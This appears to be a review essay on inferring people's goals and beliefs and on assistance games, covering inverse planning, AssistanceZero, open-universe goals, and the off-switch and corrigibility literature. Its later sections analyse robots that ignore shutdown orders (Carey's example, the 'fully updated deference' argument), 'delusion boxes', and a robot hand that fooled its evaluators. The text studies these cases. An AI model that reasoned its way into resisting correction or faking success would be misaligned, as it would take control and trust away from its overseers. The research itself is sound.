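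If the robot assigns an even chance to her having the false belief, it should average over both maps. The probability that she would go north if she wanted the library is then 0.5, halfway between 0.12 and 0.88, and the probability that she wants the café is 0.64.

Her belief also affects what would help her. If she wants the library, the robot can tell her that the eastern road is open, but it has no reason to mention the road if it has already concluded that she wants the café.

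In Baker and colleagues' 2009 model, the person could see the whole maze. Rawat and Rust note that Baker and other colleagues extended the approach in 2017 to people who may act on false beliefs. But an observer who knows neither the person's goal nor their beliefs can explain the same step in two ways: the person is going to the café with a correct map, or to the library with a wrong one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a false belief is part of the person's planner, so their result about unknown planners still applies.

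### Learning beliefs from known goals

An observer can separate a person's beliefs from their goals by watching them pursue a goal the observer already knows. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use training tasks with known reward functions to learn a user's mistaken beliefs about how things move. Their method then uses those beliefs to infer what the user wants in new tasks.

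Recordings of the training tasks show what happened after each action, but the method needs to find out what the user *expected* to happen. It therefore works backwards from the user's choices. It assumes that the user is noisily rational according to their own picture, and that they value action a in state s at

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

R is the known reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. The expectation E is over the next states the user expects, which may differ from the real ones. The method searches for the beliefs about next states under which these values make the user's recorded actions most probable.

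A single training task is not enough to infer what a user believes about the effects of actions. If the task is to reach a flag, the belief that every action leads straight to the flag could explain any behaviour. Tasks with flags in different places make this explanation much less plausible. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the inferred beliefs to outcomes that some action could really produce, which improved accuracy when the user's beliefs were close to the truth.

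They tested the method on simulated users whose beliefs were badly wrong. A standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed the users knew how their world worked, failed to learn their rewards. When they gave it the beliefs their method had learned, it recovered the rewards accurately. Another version estimated rewards and beliefs together, without known training tasks. It beat chance but did much worse than the two-stage method, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

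Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as nine training tasks. People played as though they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected a slower game. To assist them, the program calculated where each command would have taken the craft in that slower game, then chose the real action that came closest to the same result.

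With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their average rating for "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. For "My actions were carried out", it rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that the assistance worked but weaker evidence that the method found the players' beliefs, which nobody could check directly. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and the study compared it only with unassisted play, so the slower speed alone might have produced some of the benefit. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know how something moves but plan with a simpler model because the accurate one is too demanding.

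The method assumes that the user's beliefs stay the same throughout. It also needs a simple description of those beliefs. In the continuous tasks, this description had at most seven adjustable numbers, such as engine power and game speed. Describing a person's beliefs about a household would take many more.

### What an observer has to hold fixed

Economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their choices. In their August 2026 review of methods from economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust divide the unknowns into rewards, beliefs about what each action will lead to, and how steeply the person discounts the future.

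Behaviour alone contains too little information to recover a person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate. With two states and two actions, a policy consists of two free numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each state. An observer would have to recover four rewards, four probabilities that the person expects, and a discount rate from those two numbers.

An observer who knows the rewards can recover beliefs, given some restrictions on their form. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that winning a game was worth 1 to the server and losing it 0. This let them estimate how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. The estimate would be wrong if servers also cared about something else, such as saving energy for the next game.

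To recover rewards instead, researchers usually assume "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They also fix the discount rate and the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. They need the anchor because choices reveal only differences in value. For a noisily rational person with a β of 1,

log[π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in state s. At the junction, log(0.88/0.12) is 2, so an observer can infer that north is worth 2 more than east to her. The observer can't infer how much either is worth. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues used the option to stop reading as an anchor and set its value at 0.

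A wrong anchor can be hard to detect because the recovered rewards may fit all the observed behaviour perfectly but give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Another option is to observe the same person in two sufficiently different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that this can identify the rewards up to a constant, but the method still requires knowing how the person thinks each environment works.

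Some newer methods learn directly from records of states, actions and results, without estimating probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations. If the records show other people using the eastern road, such a method would treat the woman at the junction as if she knew the road was open.

### People who are still learning

People's beliefs also change. The woman may find out tomorrow that the road is open, and her earlier journeys will then be a poor guide to her later ones. People can also be wrong about what they will enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system records which films the viewer chooses but not how much they enjoy each one.

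If a film recommender assumes only that a viewer's average enjoyment will approach the best possible, it may never learn more than their favourite genre. Someone who always picks thrillers might dislike everything else or like every genre equally. But the recommender can still do nearly as well as the viewer by recommending whatever they chose last. If each film is worth between 0 and 1, its total shortfall exceeds the viewer's by at most 1.

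If the system instead assumes that the viewer is noisily rational and that their estimates of each genre become accurate over time, it can infer the relative values of the genres from how often the viewer chooses each. With a β of 1, someone who picks 88 thrillers and 12 comedies values a thriller at about 2 more than a comedy. Early choices distort the count because the viewer was still finding out what they liked, but this distortion shrinks as the record grows. The inferred values are less reliable for someone who rarely chooses some of the genres, since there is little evidence about those genres.

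### Misjudging what an agent will do

People who give an agent instructions also rely on their beliefs about the agent. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, give the example of someone who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot uses the nearest tea leaves, which are old and of poor quality. The person wanted good tea but didn't mention the leaves, perhaps because it hadn't occurred to them that the robot might use bad ones.

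Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if the robot has some plan that achieves it but not the person's true goal. A person who knows what they want can still state a misaligned goal, for example by leaving something out because they wrongly predicted what the robot would do.

Suppose the person also describes a plan: fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the top of the cupboard and make the tea. The person doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can't follow the plan, but it can simulate it using the person's model of the robot. In the result the person expects, the tea is made, the leaves are good and the robot has used the ladder. The person's true goal must include the tea and may include either or both of the other facts.

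If the robot can achieve everything in that expected result another way, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, such as whether using the ladder matters. If the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can make the tea with good leaves some other way. A general question such as "Is tea all you want?" would be less useful, because people don't think to mention conditions they take for granted, such as making the tea with water.

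To decide which questions to ask first, the robot estimates the probability that each fact f is part of the goal:

P(f is in the goal) ∝ exp(−β × |length of the person's plan − length of the best plan that includes f|)

It applies inverse planning to a plan the robot cannot carry out, calculating both lengths using the person's model of the robot. Fetching a ladder is a waste of effort if any tea will do, but makes sense if the leaves have to be good.

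In the tea example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. They compared it with asking about every fact the person expected but had not stated. The method needed no questions in 13 of the problems, and in another it reduced the number from 55 to about 29. It helped less with the block problems, which had only three to eight facts to ask about.

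These tests used only simulated people. The researchers gave each one false beliefs by deleting some of the conditions and effects of the robot's actions, and the simulated person answered every question correctly. The robot also knew the person's model completely. A real robot would have to learn this model and would face all the difficulties that Reddy and colleagues did.

### Misjudging what an agent has done

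Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of how the systems behave, but evaluators can rate only what they think happened. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes just moved in front of the ball, but evaluators watching a video thought it had succeeded and rated it highly.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attributing such ratings to the behaviour the evaluator *believed* they saw. A high rating for the misplaced hand would then count as evidence that the evaluator values grasping the ball. In their model, an evaluator perceives features to varying degrees, multiplies each degree by how much they value that feature, and adds up the results.

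One of their examples concerns a child, Alice, who rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 give two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is that Alice values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. Given these values, story 1 implies that she values rule-breaking at −2, and story 3 implies that she values scariness at 1. These four values are enough to predict her opinion of any other story if no other features matter to her.

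In general, ratings determine the value of every possible behaviour if each behaviour's true features can be reproduced by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature lists the evaluator perceived. Prior knowledge can sometimes replace a rating. For example, story 3 is unnecessary if children who like scary stories always dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

A system can infer what an evaluator values even when the evaluator misperceives something, if it knows what they missed. Suppose a programmer values working code at 1 and a security flaw at −5, but misses a flaw in a working program and rates the program 1. A system that knows they missed the flaw would conclude that the rating contains no information about flaws, whereas one that assumes they saw it would conclude that flaws don't matter to them. If the programmer notices a flaw in another working program and rates that program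 −4, the system can infer that a flaw is worth −5 and apply this value to the first program too.

However, the condition fails if the programmer never notices a flaw in anything they rate. Even a reward function that favours security flaws would then fit all their ratings. This is a serious limitation for the systems Lang and Forré have in mind, which may become too capable for people to evaluate fully.

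The theory also assumes exact ratings and a known model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and the ratings still determine a single answer. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system but do not test this.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

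Knowing someone's goal is not always enough to predict what they will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how well an observer could predict an AI agent's behaviour in new conditions without knowing its world model. They began with favourable assumptions: the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, the agent always picks the action it expects to be best, and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the conditions where the observer has watched it.

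In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to make as many patients healthy as possible. In the observed data, 40 per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients are healthy after B, but only half are healthy after A. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that gives everyone this blood pressure.

The observed results do not show how the other 60 per cent of patients would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. The system could believe that a treatment would succeed for all of them or for none, so it might expect A to succeed for 20 to 80 per cent of all patients and B for 40 to 100 per cent. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that fit the same observations but lead to opposite choices.

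| Possible world model | Expected success with A | Expected success with B | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

To rule out A, the observer would need the lowest possible success rate for B to be higher than the highest possible rate for A. With the same success rates among patients who have the relevant blood pressure, those patients would have to make up more than two-thirds of the patients observed. More generally, an observer can predict better when the new conditions were common in the old data. Observing the agent in several environments also helps, as does knowing more about what causes what.

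If the observer and the agent know that something will change but not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice, however much past behaviour is on record. Weaker assumptions about the agent also widen the bounds. With exact beliefs, the system could expect B to do at most 40 percentage points worse than A, but up to about 55 points worse when Bellot and colleagues allowed its beliefs to be slightly inaccurate. If the agent's real goal could differ from the apparent one in any way, its past behaviour would not constrain its choice in the new conditions.

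Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour, even in familiar conditions. Under one definition, a decision is unfair if it would have turned out differently for the same person had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues proved that an agent's behaviour can never rule out that it believes its decisions are fair in this sense, and can never show that it believes they are even close to fair.

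Bellot and colleagues wrote about AI, but their proofs apply to any agent whose decisions a causal model can represent, however it works internally. People are probably harder to predict than the idealised agent in those proofs, because they make mistakes in familiar conditions and an observer rarely knows their goals for certain. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that knowing everything a person would do does not reveal their goal. Bellot and colleagues' result suggests that knowing a person's goal is also not enough to predict what they would do. A robot might know that the woman at the junction wants to reach the library and still be unable to predict her route after a new bridge opens, because her route depends on where she thinks the bridge leads.

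The bounds apply to an observer who can only watch, but a robot can also ask people what they believe. The robot at the junction gave the café a probability of 0.64 when it assumed an even chance that the woman had the wrong map. If the robot asks her and trusts her answer, that probability should fall to 0.5 if she says she thought the eastern road was closed, and rise to 0.88 if she says she knew it was open.

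## Assistance games: helping while unsure of the goal

A helper is rarely certain what someone wants, but must still choose whether to act on its best guess, ask a question or wait. An assistance game models this choice as a game in which a person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows it at the start.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described an early version in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. A person picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open, and then takes turns acting with an assistant. The assistant sees everything except the goal and can choose to do nothing. Finding its best policy is extremely hard in general, even when every action has a predictable result. But Fern and colleagues proved that a simple rule that considers only the next step does nearly as well as an assistant that knows the goal, if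 the person is competent, accepts useful help and loses nothing from unhelpful offers. In two computer games, their assistants substantially reduced human players' work.

In that model, the person follows a fixed policy, like any other part of the environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player, who can choose actions partly to teach the assistant.

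### The formal definition

An assistance game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. S, T and γ are the states, transition function and discount, as before, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot. The hidden parameter θ, a member of Θ, determines what the human wants. Both players receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and each value of θ. Both players know P₀, but only the human observes θ.

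A solution is a pair of policies. The person's policy πᴴ can depend on θ, whereas the assistant's policy πᴿ can depend only on what the assistant has observed. The best pair maximises the joint expected return:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

Because the reward belongs to the person, the assistant does not adopt the person's wants as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and learns that they want coffee. If it copied their reward function, it would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in an assistance game it succeeds when the person gets coffee.

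### Why the assistant watches, asks and waits

In the earlier example, the robot has to work out what "that" on the sofa means. Suppose it gives the book a probability of 0.6 and a cushion 0.4. The right object is worth 1 to the woman, the wrong one is worth −3 because pulling it out topples a pile, and doing nothing is worth 0. Passing the book then has an expected value of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so doing nothing is better. If asking a question reduces the value to her by 0.1 and her answer settles the matter, asking is worth 0.9. The robot should therefore ask unless it is more than 97.5 per cent sure. If it could learn just as much from her next movement with a smaller reduction, it should watch instead. This behaviour follows from the shared reward, so nobody has to program the robot to be inquisitive.

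The same reasoning can make the robot accept being stopped. If it is 90 per cent sure about the book, passing it regardless is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the robot starts to reach for the book but lets her stop it, and she does so only when it is wrong, the value rises to 0.9. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that can disable its own off switch. If the robot is unsure of the person's goal, it can treat the person's pressing the switch as evidence that its plan was bad, which a power cut caused by lightning would not be.

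The person also has an incentive to be informative. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| What the person makes | Value of her items | What the robot infers if it assumes she ignores it | What the robot makes | Value of its items |
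|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | θ is above 0.5 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 |

Working alone, she would make two paperclips. When the robot is watching, she does better to give up 0.04 in value on her own items to gain 3.2 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if the robot were absent is not generally part of the best pair of policies. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act this way, but people who know that a robot is learning from them may act differently, and doing so may be the better choice.

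### AssistanceZero

For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackled one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The hidden parameter θ is the finished house. A correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and an incorrect one loses them 1.

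Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The resulting assistant could build a house when it knew the design, but it gave almost no help when the design was hidden. The reward also depended on what the person did, so it was a poor measure of whether the assistant had acted well. Early in training, PPO could detect that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do very little. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by preventing the person from building.

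AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks belong in the house, so AssistanceZero's network learns to predict both. From the history of play, the network produces four outputs:

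- the actions the assistant should consider
- the total reward it can expect from the current position
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next.

To choose an action, the program simulates many possible futures. In each one, it tries an action for the assistant, draws an action for the person from the network's predictions, and works out the resulting state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses, weighted by the network's probabilities. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at some position, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At a probability of 0.4, the placement would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant should wait. The program repeats this process to build a tree of possible futures, and favours the actions that lead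 to the best ones. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to match the results of the search, the person's real actions and the real house.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on new houses with a simulated person who had learned to imitate human players.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
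| PPO | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

The trained network did just as well in these tests when the researchers switched off the search. The benefit of the search therefore came during training, when the network learned from it which actions help.

In the human study, 16 people each built the same house five times, with a see-through blueprint on the screen that their assistants could not see. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an experienced human player, and once with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. The order varied, and nobody told them which assistant they had. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for the human player and 1.7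 for the imitator.

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one game, it built the walls one block too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed others. The imitator was a weak baseline, though. It was first trained to predict builders' actions in 10,000 simulated games, but it had only a handful of recorded sessions for learning how a human helper behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the full training that companies give chat assistants, which also uses people's ratings, because single building moves are hard to rate.

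### How far a blueprint resembles a human goal

A house is a more realistic goal than one gem out of four. There are far too many possible houses to list, but houses have structure, so an assistant can infer one part from another, such as the rest of a roof from its first row. Some kinds of help also require less knowledge than others. An assistant can dig out a foundation once the player has marked its outline, but it needs detailed information to add the decorations.

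In other ways, a blueprint is unlike most things people want. It specifies every block before work begins, it never changes, and the player can look at it at any time. A participant who decided halfway through that they preferred a lower roof would have lost points for building one. Someone furnishing a real house may not know what they like until they see it in the room. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which the person doesn't know the reward function at first and learns it from the rewards that follow their choices.

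A blueprint also makes success easy to measure, because a program can count the wrong blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in a similar way. One language model would play a person with a written task, the assistant would have to work out the task through conversation, and another model would judge the result against the description. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated person, so that the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the person hadn't noticed. Such an assistant would have good reason to ask questions. But somebody would still have written each goal in full before the conversation started. AssistanceZero is therefore strong evidence that an assistant can discover a complete, stable goal among a huge number of possibilities, but much weaker evidence about goals that people form or revise as they go.

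### Goals as sentences

Designers can sometimes name all the relevant goals in advance. In *Dreaming to Assist*, DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024) trained a world model to predict how a racing car would move and what its driver intended, such as overtaking an opponent or staying behind. An assistant then adjusted the steering and speed to suit the inferred intention. Simulated drivers performed better with the assistant than alone. A grocery shopper's possible wishes are much harder to list, since they may depend on allergies, favourite brands or what is already in the cupboard.

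*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed list with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the game. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to ingredients for a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then rule out dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

Their method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), uses a language model to write candidate goals as sentences after each round of conversation. It keeps several alternative sets of goals, discards those that have become unlikely or irrelevant, and ranks the rest. In one version, the language model compares pairs of sets and judges which better fits the conversation. A clear win adds 2 to a set's win score W, and a clear loss adds 2 to its loss score L. In a tie, both sets gain 1 win point if both seem likely, or 1 loss point if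 both seem unlikely. GOOD then estimates how often the set deserves to win:

estimated win rate = (W + 1) / (W + L + 2)

The assistant acts on a set only if this estimate is at least 0.85 and its variance is small. Three clear wins and no losses give 7/8, or 0.875, which is enough. One further clear loss would reduce it to 0.7, and the assistant would have to find out more. All the comparisons come from the same language model, so three wins may reflect the same mistake repeated, and these numbers are not ordinary probabilities that the goals are right.

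Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on ten simulated grocery shoppers and four simulated people with a household robot. A language model played each person from a written profile, such as that of a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake. They compared GOOD with an assistant that used the same language model and the whole conversation but kept no list of goals. Human raters and a language model scored the results against the profiles.

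| Assistant | Groceries, human raters | Groceries, model as judge | Household, human raters | Household, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD, pairwise comparisons | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
| GOOD, simple ranking | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |

Keeping an explicit list of goals helped in both settings, but some of the household improvement may have come from better organisation rather than better inference. The conversation-only assistant often talked at length, repeated useless actions and got stuck, which Ma and colleagues attribute to confusion as the conversation grew. The tests also had no human users. Like the Minecraft players, the simulated shoppers had complete goals from the start, set out in a profile, so GOOD wasn't tested with users who changed their minds or had never considered what they wanted.

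A person can read and correct a goal written as a sentence, such as "light, airy cake, no nuts", more easily than one encoded in a neural network. But the assistant still has to connect those words to particular products, which brings back the problem of grounding.

### When the model of the person is wrong

An assistance game still needs normative assumptions, which enter through the assistant's model of how a person would act for each possible θ.

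Laidlaw and colleagues' results show how much the choice of human model matters. They trained assistants with eight different simulated people. Two of these were efficient planners, similar to the noisily rational people in much of the theory. After five minutes, the planners had built at least 96 per cent of the house on average, while real people had built 42 per cent. Assistants trained with the planners did worst when paired with other simulated people. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play. The recordings came from only five people, so it is encouraging that the final assistant also helped the 16 people in the study.

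A poor model can even leave a person unable to correct the assistant. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2.

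Suppose she puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is building as if alone expects this move always if she wants A, and half the time if she wants B. The probability of A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The robot still assigns B the higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and again completes B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, no move gets her A.

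In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot treats her move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B and knew how the robot interpreted moves would start on top, because that leaves no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean A, and the robot completes A whatever it believed before. They proved that this reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and sending the signal has no downside for the person, but many tasks don't meet those conditions.

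Critics have objected that such a robot relies even more on assumptions about the person. If someone who wants B puts a block at the side without thinking about what that signals, the robot will confidently build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to what people do, which gives people more control. This reply is persuasive for someone who has time to learn the convention, but less so for a newcomer.

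People and assistants can also adapt to each other over many rounds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for such repeated games. They measure "assistance regret", how far the total reward falls short of what the best pair of policies would have earned.

### When the true goal is not among the hypotheses

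Bayes' rule can only move probability between goals the assistant already considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this limit can affect the argument about the off switch. In Carey's example, a robot can carry out a project whose true value is 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the project is worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign by mistake, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ.

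| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the project | 2 | −50 |
| Value the faulty robot calculates | 2 | 54 |
| Value of shutting down | 0 | 0 |

When θ is 1, the person orders the faulty robot to shut down. The order is evidence about θ, but the robot rates the project above shutting down for both values of θ, so it ignores the order. Its uncertainty about θ doesn't help because its error is in something it isn't uncertain about. Earlier proofs that uncertain robots will defer do not cover this case, because they assume that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence.

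An error in the world model can do similar damage. Under one proposed safeguard, the robot obeys for a trial period, and afterwards acts on its own judgement only if it predicted the person's orders accurately. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same. The person always chooses the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect. Once the trial period ends, the robot performs the bad one every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

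Carey prefers a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and works even if the rest of the system contains errors. The person in the example can then order the safe alternative first, and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. But the override is not enough if the robot can find a way around it. Rewarding the robot for shutting down may lead even a correctly programmed robot to shut itself down instead of doing its job.

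Open-universe methods reduce the risk of missing a goal by proposing new goals during a conversation. They offer less protection against errors in how the system scores outcomes, like the one Carey describes.

### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

The "fully updated deference" argument is the most direct challenge to the idea that uncertainty keeps an assistant under control. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to work by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games.

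The assistant defers because the person knows something it does not. But it could instead learn everything it can by watching people and then act on its own conclusions. Once it has learned all it can, a person's objection gives it no new information. If the assistant can foresee this, it may already have a reason to avoid being shut down, so that it can finish learning and act later.

In the sofa example, suppose the woman always stops the robot when it reaches for the wrong object, but also stops it by mistake 5 per cent of the time when it reaches for the right one. If p is the probability that the robot is right, letting her stop it is worth 0.95p, and ignoring her is worth p − 3(1 − p). Once the robot is more than about 98.4 per cent sure it is right, it expects to do better by ignoring her.

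Keeping the robot permanently unsure does not solve the problem. The robot defers to people only if it believes their behaviour is a good guide to their goal, and in that case it can learn the goal from it. If some uncertainty can never be resolved, the robot will average over the remaining possible goals and pursue that average as it would any fixed goal.

Defenders can reply that if an assistant has learned what someone wants, it does no harm by ignoring that person's mistaken objection. In the example, the woman gets more of what she wants on average, as long as the robot's 98.4 per cent figure is accurate. The disagreement is therefore about whether an assistant's confidence will be justified. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the worry with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. People could teach it a great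 deal about colours without giving it a reason to stop. Carey argues that designers who relied on uncertainty alone would need an assistant that was uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference an objective in its own right instead of relying on uncertainty. The proposed agent has five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. The task ranks last, and no amount of success at it can outweigh the other four. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game in which neither player sees everything. The agent has a reason to stop even when it is certain that the person is mistaken. However, programmers would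 still have to specify deference correctly, and the agent would need a world model that lets it recognise when someone is trying to stop it.

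## Giving an agent a goal described in its own world model

A world model that predicts a household well has to predict the people who live there, so it probably contains a lot of information about what they want. Several researchers have proposed finding that information and using it as the goal for the agent's planning. Designers would then select something the agent had already learned instead of writing down every possible goal in advance, as they do in most assistance games.

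### Goals about the room, not the camera

Suppose a designer rewards a robot whenever its camera shows a tidy room. The robot can tidy the room, or it can tape a photograph of a tidy room over the lens. Researchers call a device that lets an agent fake its own observations a "delusion box". An agent whose goal depends only on its observations has good reason to use one.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses this problem by defining the utility function over the agent's learned model of its environment, not over its observations. A utility function is much like a reward function, although it often scores a whole course of events instead of a single step. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard explained the idea using his dogs. He learns how they are through his senses, but he judges their well-being by his mental model of them. He avoids delusions about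 them because a delusion would make that model inaccurate and leave him unable to look after them. In the same way, a robot that models its own actions can account for having just covered the lens and predict that the books are still on the sofa.

This is difficult because the agent learns its model after the designers have defined its goal. A designer could attach a reward to the entry "book in hand" in the two-state table of the sofa, but a trained neural network has no such labelled entry. Hibbard suggested writing a specification that would match the right objects once the model had learned them. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* calls this difficulty the "Pointers Problem": people's values depend on highly abstract things, but it is much easier to aim an AI at a simple function of its sensory data.

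### Describing the goal in English

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner suggested using language to do the pointing. The scheme trains a single internal representation that serves both the agent's sensors and written text. If O is an observation, S the model's internal state and T a piece of text, the system learns four functions:

- (Oₜ, Sₜ) → Sₜ₊₁, which updates the internal state
- (Oₜ, Sₜ) → Oₜ₊₁, which predicts the next observation
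- S → T, which describes a state in words
- T → S, which turns a description into a state.

The system links words to its internal state rather than to the camera image, so "the book is on the sofa" can stay true when the camera turns away. Steiner wanted words and the world to share associations but not dynamics, because the order of sentences is a poor guide to how events unfold. Most of the training needs no labels, since the system can learn to compress and reconstruct camera footage and text separately. It needs captioned footage only to learn to translate between them.

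A designer types a description of a good outcome, such as "the books are in the box" or, more ambitiously, "human values are satisfied". The system converts the description into a direction in the space of internal states, and the agent chooses the actions it predicts will take the world furthest in that direction.

The hope is that the agent will understand requests better as it becomes more capable. A hand-written reward function does not improve with the agent. But an agent with a better world model might infer that the same instruction, "clear the books", does not cover the one with a library stamp.

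One objection is that a short command cannot contain enough information to specify what people want. *Natural language alignment*, which proposes something similar for advanced language models, replies that the model's understanding of language can supply the rest. If the model already has a million concepts, picking one takes only about 20 bits, so a short command can be enough, provided the right concept is among them.

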